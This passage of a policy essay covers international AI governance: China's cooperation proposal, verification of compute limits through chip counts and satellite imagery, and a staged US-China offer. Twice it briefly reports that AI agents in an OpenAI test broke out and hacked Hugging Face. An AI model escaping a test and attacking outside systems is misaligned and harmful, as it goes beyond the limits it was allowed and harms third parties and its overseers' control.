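China has made its own offer, mostly to countries other than the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI. Like Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, the plan starts with sharing the benefits and leaves control for later. Li did not offer to limit Chinese training or to admit foreign inspectors. The nearest American equivalent is a scholar's proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace," which Hatz describes.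 Under it, states that regulate their own AI companies would share the benefits with one another and deny the essential inputs to states that stay outside.

Other governments pressed for more that same week in September. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better incident reporting.

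Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, thought this too weak. He wants every country to license AI companies and bar those that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. This would let states without leading models put pressure on those that have them, since a large group of countries could refuse to buy American or Chinese AI, at some cost to their own economies. The smaller members of the UNAEC, such as Canada, had no similar leverage because they were not buying American bombs.

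### The case for keeping the lead

Many people in Washington would say that a democracy should not negotiate away its advantage over a dictatorship. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democracies are best placed to develop powerful AI responsibly, because they have independent oversight and voters can change course. OpenAI profits from American leadership, but its argument is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, since Americans can vote out a government that misuses AI and Chinese citizens cannot. The argument is a weaker reason to refuse limits that bind both countries, and it offers little reassurance to Brazilians, who can vote in neither.

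A more practical argument is that a lead is useful for safety. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage over China. It also recommends using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare verification, so it treats leading and bargaining as compatible. But a lead provides time only if the leader slows down at some point, and leverage is useful only if the leader trades it for something. The United States did neither between 1946 and 1949, when its monopoly ended.

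Some critics accept the aim of a treaty but think that nobody could check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, points out that inspection exposes other secrets, which was also the Soviet worry, and that a government can hardly prove it has no hidden project. The methods are also immature, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Chips that reliably report what they are doing are probably two to five years away, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues accept. In August 2026, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that engineers had mostly agreed on a first design, in which one side declares what its chips are doing and the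 other checks with devices attached from outside.

Data centres are easier to find. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites with their owners' announcements and found discrepancies that only the images revealed. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find centres with around 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty with those below 100.

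Whether that is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach two limits under the draft treaty's assumptions, which include that one H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
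| 75,000 | 4 hours | 5 months |

Inspectors must find almost every chip to enforce a limit of 10²⁴, but they can make some mistakes and still enforce a limit of 10²⁷. Larsen's group expects to locate 98.5 percent of all chips. If a country had five million H100s, the missing 1.5 percent would be 75,000, enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit in an afternoon.

A freeze also makes cheating more rewarding, because a secret project overtakes everyone who has stopped. Under Plan A the open projects continue, using nearly all the chips, and the group calculates that a cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 gives the same reason for keeping any pause short.

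Other critics think the danger is overstated. One commenter on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* suggests that almost every disagreement about the plan depends on whether AI far beyond human ability is a real prospect. If it is not, freezing research for decades would needlessly deprive the world of new medicines and economic growth. The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can get out of a test and do harm, but not that they could overpower humanity.

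A rough calculation shows why disclosure and inspection could be justified at a lower risk of catastrophe than a long freeze. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. A long freeze that loses 100 units of benefits and halves the risk is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 20 percent. Disclosure and inspection that impose a burden of 2 units and cut the risk by a tenth are worthwhile if the chance is above 2 percent. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations would judge the harm to be far greater and might support the freeze at very low odds. But a government that doubts the danger could still accept disclosure and inspection.

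### A staged offer

The talks of the 1940s suggest several rules for an offer. The leader's advantage should stop growing at the start, whereas the American stockpile kept growing. The leader should give something up before it gets an answer. The follower should receive something of value early, and no government should have a veto over inspections. It also makes sense to ask for disclosure of the largest sites first, since both sides can already check those.

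In the example below, the United States starts seven months ahead, which is within the likely range, and its largest training run so far has used 10²⁷ FLOP. All the numbers are illustrative. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents.

| Stage | The United States | China | How each side checks | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move, months 1 to 3 | Trains nothing above 10²⁷ FLOP; tells other governments which dangerous abilities its best models have | Nothing yet | Outside evaluators in American companies | 6 months |
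| Declarations, months 4 to 6 | Keeps the ceiling; declares all data centres above 100,000 chips | Accepts the ceiling; makes the same declaration | Satellite images, electricity use, one visit to each site | 6 months |
| Inspection, months 7 to 12 | Declares centres above 10,000 chips; licenses 50,000 chips for inspected Chinese centres | Makes the same declaration; stops its companies publishing models that fail agreed safety tests | Resident inspectors, cameras, ten surprise visits a year to any site | 5 months |
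| Joint limits, year 2 | Declares centres above 1,000 chips; licenses another 200,000 | Makes the same declaration; opens its chip factories | Devices that check what the chips are doing | 4 months |
| Wider membership, year 3 | Gives other members defensive tools and a say in the safety tests | The same | Inspectors from many countries | 4 months |

The ceiling is the same for both countries, but at first it limits only the United States, because Chinese companies are further below it. American companies could still improve their methods, so the American lead would shrink slowly. The safety tests would also apply to American companies that publish their models.

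Each stage would end when both technical teams had signed a list of counts agreed in advance, such as the number of sites visited. Neither country could decide alone that a stage was over, as some of Baruch's military advisers wanted the United States to do. If the teams could not agree within 60 days, either country could leave.

A government that refused a surprise visit for more than 72 hours would be in breach, without a vote. The other side could then ignore the ceiling after 30 days, and the United States could stop licensing chips. The agreement would not authorise sabotage or air strikes. Governments might still resort to them, but authorising force in advance would make the treaty harder to sign and every disputed inspection more dangerous.

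### Whether the offer survives the objections

China would have to decide whether it was safer inside the agreement than outside. In the declaration stage it would reveal the sites of its largest data centres, but satellites can already find most of these, whereas the Soviet Union's uranium mines were much better hidden. If the United States left after the inspection stage, China would be five months behind instead of seven and would have 50,000 additional advanced chips, a better position than Baruch offered Moscow. Surprise visits to undeclared sites would again be a point of dispute, since some of those sites would be military. The inspectors would need only to see whether a building contained large numbers of AI chips, and the two sides could agree to cover everything else from view.

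The American lead would shrink from seven months to four over two years, and China would buy 250,000 chips. Even if China diverted all of the first 50,000, they would need about eight months to complete one training run at the ceiling. The larger sale would wait until devices could check what the chips were doing. In return, the United States would learn where China's large clusters are, and Chinese companies would stop publishing dangerous models that anyone can download. Someone who expects the American lead to grow into a monopoly would think this a bad trade, but would also have to believe that China would not interfere.

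Hidden chips matter less here than in a freeze. After the inspection stage, one undeclared cluster of just under 10,000 chips would take more than three years to match the ceiling. Ten such clusters working together could do it in about four months, so inspectors would have to use the surprise visits and chip sales records to detect hiding across multiple sites.

The ceiling's most serious weakness is that methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would have to drop to about 3 × 10²⁶ after a year to hold ability constant. If it falls twentyfold each year, as one MIRI researcher expects, the ceiling would have to drop to 5 × 10²⁵, and secret clusters would become a much greater threat. The two governments would need to review the ceiling at least every six months, using tests of what the models can do. If AI systems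 began to speed up research sharply, even that might be too slow, and the only remaining options would be limits on research or full publication. *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the case for publication in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that."

Because American companies own the models, the United States would need their consent or a new law to take the first step. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators, which would provide some of the verification. A limit on training would be a much bigger concession, and each company would want assurance that its competitors faced the same limit.

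Trump's rejection of international schemes would rule out the later stages for now. The opening move and the declarations may still be possible, because they require no world body. The United States and China could use their existing dialogue to exchange lists of their largest data centres, and each could check the other's list with satellite images.
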